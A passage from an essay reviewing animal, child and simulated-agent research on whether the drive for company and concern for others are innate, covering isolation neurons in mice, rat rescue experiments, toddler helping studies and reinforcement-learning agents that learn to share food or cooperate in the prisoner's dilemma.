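Liu and colleagues also asked how a mouse knows it is alone. They kept sisters on either side of a divider with holes, so that the mice could hear and smell each other but not touch. After three days, these mice were as eager for contact as mice that had been completely alone. Sight didn't matter much either, because blind and sighted mice behaved alike. But mice given a drug that dulls touch took longer to satisfy their need for company.

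The researchers then borrowed Harlow's idea and gave mice a choice between a bare tunnel and one lined with soft cloth. In one strain, mice that had been alone for a day preferred the cloth tunnel, but mice living in groups did not. Running through the cloth tunnel 30 times made isolated mice want less contact with other mice, but running through the bare tunnel did not. In recordings of only 42 neurons, the cloth also quieted more than 90% of the isolation neurons and activated about a third of the reunion neurons. Mice from another strain showed no preference for cloth, so touch may matter less to them.

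The circuit keeps mice together, but it isn't clear that it responds specifically to other mice, since cloth can partly satisfy it. This finding could support an explanation of affiliation without a social reward, but that explanation would rely on a reward for gentle touch that makes a well-fed mouse feel bad when it is alone. Such a reward is very different from the food and water in Gewirtz's theory.

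The comparison with hunger also has limits, because long isolation may make an animal worse at getting the company it lacks. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* distinguishes isolation of less than a week, which can make animals seek more company, from isolation of more than two weeks, which has harmful effects that worsen with time.

### Ten hours alone

Tomova and colleagues (2020) compared the wish for company with hunger in 40 adults. Each participant spent one day alone from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m., without email, social media or fiction. On another day, they fasted for ten hours. After each day, the researchers scanned the participants' brains while showing them pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and flowers.

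After the day alone, 36 of the 40 felt lonelier than at the start, and they wanted company more. On average they rated this craving at 66 out of 100, compared with 80 for food after fasting. In another experiment, *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, isolation also increased people's loneliness and desire for contact, but not their hunger. These effects were only about half as large as those of fasting on hunger and the desire for food.

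The brain scans are less convincing than the ratings. Tomova and colleagues looked at a part of the midbrain that contains many dopamine neurons. Social pictures produced more activity there after isolation than after fasting when the researchers used the spots in each person's midbrain that responded most to novelty and the chance of winning money, but not when they used an anatomical atlas. Even in those spots, the response to social pictures after isolation wasn't reliably higher than on an ordinary day. Part of the difference between isolation and fasting may have come from fasting, which tended to reduce the response.

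A computer program was trained to tell from midbrain activity whether a hungry person was looking at food or flowers. When the same program was tested on isolated people, it distinguished social pictures from flowers with only 54.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On the ordinary day, its accuracy was 53.4%.

People clearly miss company after ten hours, but this experiment provides only weak evidence that their brains respond as they do to hunger. Even a stronger result wouldn't show that the craving is innate. As Tomova and colleagues note, the same midbrain region responds when people crave addictive drugs, and those cravings are acquired. The participants had also had at least 18 years to learn the benefits of company. Those who were lonely before the experiment craved company less than the others after the day alone, which could mean either that they had stopped expecting much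 from it or that long loneliness had weakened the drive.

### Is the need for company only part of a more general need?

Atzil and colleagues think the same systems regulate the body during isolation and hunger, which would explain why the two have something in common. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* offers some support for this view. In this experiment, mice sought more company and ate more after a short time alone, and those that ate more tended to prefer company more strongly. Activity in the insular cortex during isolation affected how much company the mice wanted afterwards, and this region also features in Atzil and colleagues' theory.

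Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that hunger didn't activate their isolation neurons. When they stimulated a pathway from these neurons to a region that controls appetite, the mice ate less. Their isolated mice also lost weight. The results of the two experiments therefore conflict on whether isolation makes mice hungrier, perhaps because the mice or the length of isolation differed.

Shared brain regions would in any case be weak evidence for Atzil and colleagues' view, because food, money and company could all act on the same dopamine neurons and still be separate rewards. The best evidence for a separate need is that some neurons respond to isolation and not to hunger. Atzil and colleagues could reply that a small mammal's body needs contact with others, so a circuit that detects a lack of contact is still regulating the body. But they would then be accepting an innate need for contact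 and disagreeing mostly about what to call it.

### Learned expectations that trigger an instinct

Some evidence seems to count against both views. If children learned to love whoever benefits them, they would avoid parents who punish them for coming close, but often they don't. If attachment were a fixed instinct, a neglected child would approach a kind new foster parent as readily as any other child would, but early mistreatment can make later relationships harder. *A computational perspective on social attachment* (Chumbley and Steinhoff, 2019) proposes a mixture of the two views to explain both findings.

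In their model, every child is born wanting to be close to adults. She learns which of four types an adult belongs to. A responsive adult lets her be close when she approaches, and a perverse one only when she holds back. An attentive adult is always available and a negligent one never is, whatever she does. The child's motivation to approach is:

(1 − 2e) × (p₂ − p₁) + b − s

Here p₂ is how likely she thinks it is that the adult is responsive, p₁ is how likely she thinks it is that the adult is perverse, and e is how often adults act out of character. This first part is sensible planning. The other two terms are instincts that her expectations trigger. The urge to approach, b, grows with each rewarding contact by the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The urge to withdraw, s, is 1 if she is at least 75% sure that the adult is negligent, and 0 otherwise.

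Suppose e is 0.2, and a girl thinks there is a 70% chance that her father is perverse and a 20% chance that he is responsive. Planning alone gives 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3, so she should hold back. But if she has had enough good moments with adults for b to be 0.5, the total is 0.2, and she goes to him anyway. Another girl, who has known mostly negligent adults, meets a stranger and thinks there is an 80% chance that he is negligent, a 15% chance that he is responsive and a 5% chance that he is perverse. Planning gives 0.06, which slightly favours approaching him. But with b at 0.2 and s at 1, the total is −0.74, so she keeps away and is slow to find out that he is kind.

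Chumbley and Steinhoff don't test their simulation on real children. They also assume that closeness is innately rewarding, so the simulation can't be evidence for that claim. But it does show how a child could be born wanting company and still learn not to seek it, which is why the effects of a bad childhood don't show whether the wish for company is innate. Harlow's late-adopted monkeys may have been in a similar position when they screamed at the cloth mother, since they soon clung to it.

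### Autism and the wish for company

If people have an innate drive for company, it might be weak in some of them while their other drives are normal. The psychologist Robert Schultz and two colleagues propose something like this in *Social motivation, reward and the roots of autism*, an article from around 2012. On their theory, autistic children find people less rewarding from early in life and so pay less attention to them. The children therefore get less practice with faces, tones of voice and conversation, which leads to many of their later social difficulties.

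Schultz and colleagues pointed out a problem with treating autistic people's weaker responses to social rewards as evidence for a separate social drive. In the studies available to them, autistic people also responded more weakly to the prospect of money. They concluded that autism probably involves a general difference in motivation. They also warned that the social reward in these studies was typically a photograph of a smiling stranger, which is a weak reward for anyone.

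The theory remains disputed. Many autistic people say that they want friends, and someone who wants company may still avoid eye contact because it is uncomfortable. Schultz and colleagues themselves estimate that about half of autistic people have high anxiety, which could keep them away from company they want. For now, autism provides little evidence about whether the wish for company has its own innate circuit, and the experiments on mice provide much better evidence.

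### Company without concern

Even in those experiments, the animals could want company without caring how their companions felt. Harlow's monkeys became attached to a dummy that couldn't feel anything. After weeks apart they would rush to it and rub their faces against it, then bite it and tear its cloth cover. The late-adopted monkeys played with their cloth mothers roughly enough to damage them. Liu and colleagues measured how much time the mice spent together, and a few minutes in a cloth tunnel could replace some of that time. If the girl with the toy rabbit had only this kind of drive, she would be unhappy alone and glad to have her brother in the room. She would mind his sadness only if it made him leave or stop playing with her.

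## Evidence on whether concern for others is innate

A girl who fetches a plaster for her brother's scraped knee may want him to feel better. She may also want the crying to stop or want him back in the game, or she may have learned that his crying usually gets her into trouble. Experimenters can sometimes tell these motives apart by changing what helping leads to, or by offering another way to get the same result, such as a quiet room next door where she can't hear him cry.

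### Rats that stop pressing for food

For *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others* (1959), the psychologist Russell Church trained rats to press a bar for food, then measured how much they slowed down while a nearby rat received electric shocks. At first, any slowing soon wore off. According to popular accounts such as Discover's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, and some scientific reviews, pressing the bar delivered the shocks, and the rats gave up food to spare the other rat. Church mentions no connection between the bar and the shocks in his own summary of the paper.

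Church then gave some of the rats six brief shocks, each after 30 seconds of shocks to another rat. Afterwards, these rats pressed the lever far less whenever another rat was in pain. The effect gradually faded but was still present after ten days. Rats that had never been shocked didn't show this effect. Rats whose own shocks came at unrelated times also pressed less, but the drop was smaller.

Most of the effect therefore came from rats learning that another rat's pain predicted their own, as they might have learned with a tone. The smaller effect of unrelated shocks could be sensitization, in which an animal that has been hurt reacts more strongly to many things. *Response suppression to a distressed conspecific* (1980) reported two later experiments that supported both explanations and gave no clear evidence of concern, innate or acquired. Pigeons behave somewhat like Church's rats. Watanabe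 and Ono (1986) found that every pigeon they tested responded less while its neighbour received shocks, but that this effect wore off with repetition.

Church's experiment is a poor test of concern, though. If pressing the bar didn't cause the shocks, a rat that cared about its neighbour couldn't have helped it by giving up food.

In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) let rats press either of two levers for a sugar pellet. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, pressing that lever also gave the rat next door a one-second shock. Nine of 24 rats clearly switched to the other lever. When the neighbour received similar shocks at times unrelated to the choice of lever, none of eight rats switched.

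The rats would give up only a limited amount of food to avoid harming their neighbour. When the harmful lever gave two pellets and the harmless one gave one, three of seven rats switched. When the harmful lever gave three pellets, none of 11 did. A rat that switched in the first case but not the second would value its neighbour's comfort at between one and two pellets.

These rats had all received four shocks before the experiment. Only two of the 14 rats that hadn't been shocked switched, which could easily be chance. Switching also fell when the researchers used a drug to shut down part of the anterior cingulate cortex, which responds both to a rat's own pain and to another's. The rats seem to avoid causing pain because it distresses them, but the experiment doesn't show whether they want their neighbour to be well. Christian Keysers, who led the group, told Neuroscience News that he didn't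 know whether the rats' motive was selfish or altruistic.

Experiments on monkeys have the same difficulty. According to *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis*, rhesus monkeys will refuse to pull a chain that brings them food if it also shocks a companion. In work that Jules Masserman and colleagues published in 1964, one monkey stopped pulling for 12 days. But *The Evolution of Morality*, a teaching page about this research, notes that monkeys were more likely to starve themselves if they had received shocks themselves.

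### How a rat learns that another rat's fear matters

A frightened rat freezes, and the sudden silence can make its cagemate freeze too, but only if the cagemate has had shocks before. Cruz, Heinemans and colleagues (2020) found in *Freezing Displayed by Others Is a Learned Cue of Danger* that shocks had this effect only if the cagemate had frozen during the session in which it received them. Freezing without shocks had no effect. The researchers then used light to activate neurons that make a rat freeze, and paired this freezing with shocks. These rats later froze when another rat did.

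The rat learns that its own stillness goes with danger, and then treats another rat's stillness as the same signal. This is a learned prediction and doesn't require innate concern for others. Heyes thinks babies come to be upset by other babies' cries in a similar way.

The evidence about cries of pain is less clear. Packheiser, Soyman and colleagues (2023), in *Audible pain squeaks can mediate emotional contagion across pre-exposed rats*, played recorded squeaks to rats that had received shocks. The rats froze about as much at a scrambled recording as at real squeaks, although they gave more distress calls at the real ones. Rats that heard squeaks during a milder pain later reacted no more strongly than rats that had heard them at other times. So the experiments couldn't separate learning from sensitization.

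Packheiser and colleagues also note that even rats with no experience of shocks freeze somewhat when they see another rat receive many strong ones. That reaction may be innate, but freezing protects the rat that does it and doesn't help the victim. In an early experiment, 58 rats could end another rat's shocks by pressing a bar, but they showed clear signs of fear and didn't press it.

### Freeing a trapped companion

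In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason reported that rats sometimes help a trapped cagemate. They put a rat in an arena for an hour a day with its cagemate shut in a narrow tube. The free rat could open the tube's door, though nobody had taught it to or rewarded it with food. Over 12 days, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door regularly, compared with 5 of 40 in control groups with, for example, an empty tube or a toy rat. When a second tube contained chocolate chips, the free rats usually opened both tubes and left some of the chocolate for their cagemate.

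But opening the door also gave the free rat a companion, and Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that this was what it wanted. Later experiments had conflicting results. In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) cite one in which rats stopped helping when they couldn't have contact with the freed rat afterwards, and another in which they helped anyway.

The most recent test suggests that rats will help each other even without gaining contact. In *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026), rats could free another rat from a tube that opened into a separate compartment behind a clear, perforated divider. Five of eight rats regularly freed a cagemate, and four of eight freed a stranger from an unfamiliar strain. None of eight learned to open an empty tube. In a second group,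 31 of 56 rats became regular openers. The more often a rat had opened the door, the more likely it was to open it again, so something about the result was rewarding. The reward probably wasn't closer contact, since the two rats ended up farther apart.

Rats seldom free strangers from an unfamiliar strain in the original test. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that this depends on upbringing. Rats raised with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own. The results with the divider suggest that upbringing may have more effect on whose company a rat wants than on whose distress it will relieve. But Ruzal and colleagues had only eight rats in each group, so they could have missed a moderate preference for cagemates. Their rats also got faster at freeing cagemates over the 12 days, but not at freeing strangers.

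When the researchers reduced activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system, rats became less friendly but went on opening the door. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Individual Variability in Rat Helping Behavior*, suppressing certain oxytocin neurons similarly made rats less sociable without significantly reducing their helping. So the motives to socialize and to help seem to depend on partly different circuits. They are related, though, since the rats that opened the door were also more sociable.

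### Helping to feel better

A free rat may open the door because its companion's distress is unpleasant to be near. *Why help others?*, a review of research on rodents and young children, describes an experiment in which rats that could escape to a dark room took longer to free their cagemates than rats that couldn't get away. The review also describes rats that learned to press a bar both to help a squealing rat hanging in the air and to turn off a recording of such squeals. In 1963 J. J. Lavery and P. J. Foley reported that rats pressed even more to turn off white noise.

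The same kind of test has produced clearer results with people. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues had 44 women watch another student, Elaine, apparently receive painful shocks, and then asked if they would take her place. Some could leave after seeing two of her ten trials, while others would have to watch them all. Among women who believed Elaine had values and interests very different from their own, 64% offered to help if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18% if they could leave. Among women who thought she was like them, the figures were 82% and 91%.

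If these women had only wanted relief from an unpleasant sight, those who could leave should have helped less. Some may have helped to avoid feeling guilty afterwards, and Batson spent years testing explanations of that sort. His results are good evidence that people can be concerned for others, but they don't show whether that concern is innate, since the women were adults.

Even helping that looks purposeful may involve no concern. According to *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour, free rats dig at and bite the tube holding a trapped rat, much as ants do when rescuing a trapped nestmate. Evolution could have given both animals a fixed response to a trapped companion. Mice may instead be interested in the restraint itself, as the title of *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint Tool* indicates.

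Newen and colleagues conclude that rats probably have a form of empathy that falls short of full human empathy. That seems fair, since many rats find it rewarding to end a companion's distress, even when they get no closer contact with the companion. But the rats in these experiments had grown up with other rats and could have learned that a distressed rat is a sign of danger.

### Parents with no experience of young

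When a rat gives birth for the first time, she licks her pups, carries them back to the nest if they stray and crouches over them to nurse, all without practice. A female that has never been pregnant usually avoids newborn pups at first, but Jay Rosenblatt found in 1967 that such females begin to care for pups once they have lived with them for about a week. He and Joseph Terkel later connected the blood supply of virgin rats to that of new mothers, and the virgins began caring for pups within about 15 hours.

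Something in the mother's blood made pups attractive to virgins much faster than experience does. Hormones seem to change the reward itself, before learned value has time to change much. Other virgins need a week, which they may spend learning or just getting over their fear of pups.

Experiments on mice have identified some of the cells responsible for parental care. Virgin male mice often attack pups. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues activated a group of neurons in the medial preoptic area of the brain, where Liu and colleagues later found neurons that respond to isolation. The males stopped attacking and groomed the pups instead. Destroying these neurons made females worse at caring for pups.

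Pups can also be a powerful reward. In 2001, Brandi Mattson and colleagues let mother rats choose between a place where they had been with pups and a place where they had received cocaine. Eight days after giving birth, more of the mothers preferred the place associated with pups. By the sixteenth day, when pups need less care, they preferred the place associated with cocaine.

Nursing relieves pressure in the mother's teats, and licking up her pups' urine gives her salt and water. These non-social rewards may help explain why she nurses and licks her pups, but they don't explain why she carries a lost pup back to the nest, or why activating a few neurons would make a male mouse stop attacking pups.

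Parental care is therefore the best evidence in animals for an innate reward that leads one individual to meet another's needs. But it is more limited than concern, because a mother rat responds to a pup's smell, calls and touch, and may have no idea whether it is happy. *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain* proposes that perspective taking and empathy evolved from parents' automatic responses to their young. If so, a person who worries about an adult brother may be using circuits that first evolved for caring for infants, but experiments on mother rats can't show that.

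### Toddlers who help

In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 toddlers aged 18 months. In one task, a man hanging up towels dropped a clothes peg and reached for it without success. In a comparison task, he threw the peg down on purpose. Across ten tasks of this kind, 22 of the toddlers helped at least once, usually before he asked. They helped much more often when he needed help than in the comparison tasks, so they weren't just handing things to adults.

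In 2008 Warneken and Tomasello tested whether rewards affect helping in 36 toddlers aged 20 months. After each act of helping, some toddlers received a cube they could use to make a toy jingle, some received praise, and some got no response. Later, when nobody received anything, the toddlers who had been given cubes helped on 53% of occasions, compared with 81% for those who had been praised and 89% for those who had got no response.

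This result is hard to explain if helping gets its value from material rewards. By the Rescorla-Wagner rule, helping would gain value from the cubes and lose it when they stopped, but it wouldn't become less attractive than if there had never been any cubes. Warneken and Tomasello concluded that toddlers already wanted to help and that the cubes weakened this motive. But the toddlers may have been disappointed, since rats that are used to a large reward also work less for a small one than rats that have only had the small one.

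Picking up a peg is weak evidence of concern, since the toddlers might also have helped in order to take part, or because they like to see an action finished. In 2010 Margarita Svetlova and colleagues found that 18-month-olds readily handed an adult something she needed for a task, but needed many more hints before they brought a blanket to someone who was cold. Giving up something of their own was harder still, even at 30 months.

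Robert Hepach and colleagues (2012) tracked the pupils of 36 two-year-olds, because pupils widen with arousal. The children's pupils shrank by similar amounts whether they helped an adult themselves or saw someone else do it, and stayed wider if nobody helped. This suggests the children didn't need credit for helping, which counts against a wish for approval as their motive. But a wish to relieve their own tension would produce the same result.

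By 18 months, children have also had plenty of chances to learn to help. In 2017 Audun Dahl and colleagues found that encouragement and praise more than doubled helping among infants of 13 and 14 months, but made no clear difference to older ones. Parents may help start a habit that later needs less support.

In a 2014 paper, Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck noted that researchers often play with toddlers before testing them, and suspected that the play itself might lead to helping. In their first experiment, 34 one- and two-year-olds either rolled a ball back and forth with an adult or played beside her with a separate ball while she chatted to them. Those who had rolled the ball with her were two or three times as likely to help her afterwards. In a second experiment, playing together with one adult also made children more helpful to another adult.

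So friendly company isn't enough to produce this much helping, and what happened a few minutes earlier matters a lot. A wish to be helpful might still be innate. Byrnes could say, as he could about the cooperation games, that the child now sees the adult as a friend. The commenter who argued with him could say that the child has learned to expect something back from people who take turns. Barragan and Dweck also found that older children expected more help from others after this kind of play, which fits either view. Similarly, *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* notes that an animal that has received help may become more likely to help others, not only the animal that helped it.

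### Do babies prefer helpers?

Researchers have looked for signs of concern in younger children, who have had less time to learn. Maayan Davidov and colleagues followed 165 Israeli infants from the age of three months and reported in 2021 that even at three months, the infants looked concerned when someone else was upset and seldom became upset themselves. This suggests that an infant's first response is more than shared distress. But observers had to judge concern from faces and voices, and a three-month-old has already spent hundreds of hours being fed and comforted.

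In a more famous 2007 study, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden figure with eyes that tried to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If babies chose at random, the chance of all 12 choosing the helper would be 1 in 4,096.

ManyBabies, an international group of laboratories, published a much larger test in 2025 that did not reproduce the result. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 babies, of whom 567 provided usable results. Among those who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. These babies watched the scene on video, whereas the babies in 2007 watched live puppets. That may have mattered, but switching to video shouldn't be enough to remove a basic moral preference.

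Even if babies reliably preferred helpers, that would be weak evidence that they care about others. A baby may like a helper because it expects to be helped too, just as someone might choose a generous employer without caring about the other staff.

### People who seem not to care

If concern has an innate basis, some people might be born with very little of it. Psychologists use the term "callous-unemotional traits" for a lack of guilt and of interest in other people's feelings, and children with many such traits are more likely to become psychopathic adults. The commenter traced many cases of psychopathy to abusive homes. Byrnes thinks the people usually called sociopaths were born with low arousal, so other people hardly affect them. He distinguishes them from a second group whose main problem is anger.

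Twin studies give Byrnes some support. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues used teachers' ratings to study about 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old British twins. Genes accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the most callous children and the rest, and growing up in the same family accounted for almost nothing. Antisocial behaviour was about 81% heritable in children who were callous, but about 30% in those who weren't. This fits the idea that antisocial children fall into two groups, and the commenter's explanation may suit those who aren't callous better than those who are.

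Adoption studies separate genes from upbringing more directly. Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) studied 561 children adopted soon after birth. Those whose biological mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour were more callous at 27 months. But children whose adoptive mothers gave them more praise and affection were less callous, and this warmth seemed to cancel the inherited risk. Rebecca Waller and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in 227 pairs of identical twins, where the twin who was treated more harshly tended to be more callous. Both links with parenting could partly reflect how parents respond to a difficult child.

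A randomised experiment in Romania, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, avoids that problem. It placed some young children from institutions in foster care and left others in the usual care. Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported in 2015 that, at about 12, boys from the foster care group were less callous than boys from the other group, but they found no such benefit for girls. Severe neglect can therefore make boys more callous, though it may do so by damaging an innate drive.

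The evidence for low arousal is mixed. Antti Latvala and colleagues (2015) studied about 710,000 Swedish men and found that those with the slowest resting heart rates at 18 were 39% more likely to later be convicted of violent crimes than those with the fastest. But violent people aren't necessarily callous, since someone with a slow pulse might commit crimes for excitement and still feel sorry for the victims.

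Some callous children seem to attend less to other people. Rachael Bedford and colleagues (2015) tested 213 infants at five weeks old, and those who followed a moving face less than a moving ball were more callous at two and a half. At five weeks, very few of them could have learned that kindness goes unrewarded. In 2006 Mark Dadds and colleagues found that callous boys were poor at recognising fear in photographs, but did about as well as other boys when told to look at the eyes. These findings fit Byrnes's proposal that concern begins with an innate shift of attention towards other people.

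Adults with psychopathy may likewise be able to share other people's feelings but have little reason to. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 psychopathic offenders while they watched films of hands touching lovingly or painfully. Brain regions that are active when they feel touch or emotion themselves responded less than in other men, but the difference became much smaller when the researchers asked them to empathise. This fits Byrnes's view if their innate reward is weak, and the commenter's if empathy has never benefited them.

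The heritability of kindness doesn't show whether people have an innate social reward or learn kindness from non-social rewards. A child born nearly indifferent to punishment will learn little from scolding, and could become unkind even if no one has an innate social reward. Better evidence for such a reward would come from people who learn normally from food, money and pain but don't mind when others suffer. Psychopathic offenders don't clearly fit this description, because many also learn poorly from losing money.

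## What simulated learners do without a social reward

Researchers can't choose which rewards a baby is born with, and they still disagree about which ones it has. Simulated learners avoid both problems, because a programmer writes their reward function. If agents that earn rewards only for feeding themselves start to help one another, an innate liking for smiles can't be the reason. But the programmer also builds their world, and so decides whether a favour can be returned.

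### One agent with all the food

Frans de Waal found that capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man simulated this situation in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) and extended the simulation in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

In the simplest version, one agent has an endless supply of food. At each step it either eats or passes food to its partner, which can't do anything. Each agent's energy is either high or low. An agent with high energy that gets no food has a one in ten chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it gets food. The run ends if either agent spends ten steps in a row at low energy.

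Yoshida and Man take their reward rule from Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, who proposed it in 2011:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

Here D measures how far an agent's body is from the state it should be in. D is about 0.05 (−ln 0.95) at high energy and about 3 (−ln 0.05) at low energy. Going from low to high energy therefore gives a reward of about 2.94, and going from high to low gives about −2.94.

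Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent with the food. One knew only its own energy. Another could also see its partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. A third couldn't see it, but its partner's hunger counted half as much as its own:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

They call this affective empathy. The fourth version combined the two.

Without the coupling, the agent rarely passed food to its partner, even when it could see that the partner was hungry. With the coupling, it kept both of them alive for much longer. Coupled agents that couldn't see their partner's energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. Those that could see it were more likely to pass food when the partner needed it.

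Passing food carries a small expected loss, about 0.29, because the agent has a one in ten chance of dropping from high energy, whereas eating is sure to keep it there. Without coupling, the agent gets nothing in return for passing food, so eating is always better. With coupling, feeding a hungry partner adds 0.5 × 2.94, or 1.47, to its reward. Over a single step, any coupling weight above 0.1 would make passing food worthwhile, so a much weaker concern than the one Yoshida and Man built in might also have worked.

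In two harder worlds, again only coupled agents learned to help. In one, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a partner stuck at the other end. In the second, both agents could move around a field and collect food, but either could have an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it.

### Reading a partner's face

In these first experiments, the program gave the agents an exact measure of their partners' hunger. In 2025 Yoshida and Man replaced this with something closer to a facial expression, a set of five numbers that depended on an agent's energy. Both agents produced expressions in the same way. The agent with the food learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then used what it had learned to work out its partner's.

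In the world with five squares, pairs lasted about 350 steps if the agent could only observe its partner's expression or work out its energy. They lasted about 2,150 steps if the partner's estimated hunger also affected the agent's reward, and between 2,600 and 2,800 if the agent had both. An agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies when it is 1 unit below the ideal level, so a partner that started at the ideal level and never ate would last 333 steps. Agents that knew about their partner's hunger but whose reward didn't depend on it therefore kept the partner alive hardly longer than if they had never fed it.

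Yoshida and Man were puzzled that coupling agents to a random reading of their partner's expression kept pairs alive for more than 1,100 steps, even though the agents hadn't learned to read expressions. A random reading still changes when the partner eats, which may have been enough to encourage some feeding.

Byrnes proposes that the brain recognises a friend's feelings in a similar way, using a predictor that learns from a person's own feelings and then responds to someone else's. The simulation shows that this kind of learning can guide helping. But the agents didn't learn to mind their partner's hunger. Yoshida and Man built that concern into the reward function, as Byrnes thinks the genome does.

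### Could helping have paid off?

In the first two worlds the partner couldn't act, so it could never return a favour. The run ended for both agents if the partner starved, but leaving aside discounting, an agent that was well fed at the start and end lost no reward when this happened. Agents were rewarded for reducing D, not for staying alive, so their rewards over a whole run add up to D at the start minus D at the end. For an agent that starts and ends well fed, that total is zero whether it lives for 50 steps or 2,000.

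Uncoupled agents in the field had very little reason to help. An agent that rescued its partner might later need rescuing itself, and because both agents used the same network, an agent that had learned to help would have had a partner that helped too. But each agent had an accident on only about one step in 2,000. With Yoshida and Man's discount factor of 0.99, a possible rescue at the next accident is worth only about 5% of a rescue now.

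Yoshida and Man conclude that agents need some motive beyond their own bodily balance before they will help. Their simulations support this for worlds where helping never benefits the helper, or does so only much later. The results are evidence against the idea that understanding someone's need is enough to make you want to meet it, but not against the commenter who argued with Byrnes, who claimed that being nice usually does benefit the person who is nice.

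These simulations aren't a fair test of Millidge's argument either. He thinks concern spreads because the brain represents one's own pain and other people's in much the same way. In the simulations, the network receives an agent's own energy and its partner's as separate inputs, so what it learns about one is unlikely to spread to the other.

### Partners who respond

Other researchers have studied agents that can reciprocate, mostly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 2. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point overall, and if both defect, neither gains anything. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 point and the defector gains 2.

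Agents that each learn to maximise their own points usually end up defecting. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. First, each agent is trying to learn about a partner that is also changing. Second, once both defect, neither can gain by changing on its own, although both would do better if both played tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move).

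In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues built agents that took into account how their moves would change what their partner learned. These agents rediscovered tit-for-tat, even though they were not rewarded for their partner's points. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that this surprised the researchers.

Foerster's agents needed an explicit model of their partner, but the agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) did not. They played 100-round games and remembered everything that had happened in the current game. Half of the games were against another learning agent, and half against simple programs with random chances of cooperating after each possible outcome. The agents didn't know which kind of partner they had. The learning agents ended up cooperating with each other.

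Weis and colleagues trace this to extortion. An agent that faces so many kinds of partner learns to work out during the game how its partner behaves and to adjust its own play, which leaves it open to extortion. Suppose I defect whenever you do, but cooperate 60% of the time if you always cooperate. By always cooperating, you average 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points a round, while I average 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. You would get zero by defecting, so you go on cooperating.

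A new agent trained against one that adjusted in this way learned to exploit it. When the researchers then paired two such exploiters, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both cooperated more. One type of agent was unstable, though, and some of its pairs later went back to defecting.

Cooperation also disappeared when Weis and colleagues told the agents who their partners were, or trained them only against other learners. In both cases the agents had less need to adjust during a game, so their partners had less opportunity to influence them.

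Results with language models also depend heavily on the partner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), two models that learned independently settled into mutual defection and averaged 1 point a round under that paper's scoring. When one model learned to steer its partner's learning, the partner averaged only 0.1. Meulemans and colleagues note that adding such an agent to a group of ordinary learners often improves results for everyone, so steering a partner can lead to either cooperation or exploitation.

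### When repayment stops

These agents learned to cooperate without any reward for other agents' welfare, which supports part of what Gay and the commenter believed. But their behavior doesn't show that they would cooperate without getting anything back.

The payoffs suggest that learners without a social reward wouldn't cooperate. If your partner's behavior doesn't depend on yours, you do better by defecting. You earn 2 instead of 1 when your partner cooperates, and you avoid a loss when your partner defects. Cooperating benefits you only if it makes your partner more likely to cooperate later.

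Weis and colleagues didn't report an experiment in which a reliable partner suddenly stopped cooperating. The nearest evidence comes from partway through training, when their agents often defected once they had worked out that a partner wasn't playing anything like tit-for-tat. Such an agent might cooperate a few more times before it recognised that its partner had stopped. People in Peysakhovich and Rand's experiment also gave money soon after playing games that rewarded cooperation. But the agents have a lot of practice at finding out when cooperation doesn't benefit them, so they would be unlikely to pay a brother's rent in secret for years.

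*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues, 2021) proposes that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence, including social intelligence. Weis's agents fit this proposal, since they became good at judging and influencing partners just by trying to earn points.

But social intelligence is an ability rather than a motive like kindness. The proposal also doesn't specify what the reward is for, so the reward function could include other people's happiness. Byrnes could accept the proposal and still say that kindness needs a social reward.

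Critics think the claim is too strong even for abilities. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that maximising reward doesn't explain social intelligence, among other things. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to treating reward as a single number, because people and AI systems often have conflicting aims. The girl who wants both to keep her rabbit and to cheer up her brother is an everyday example.

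### When cooperating becomes rewarding in itself

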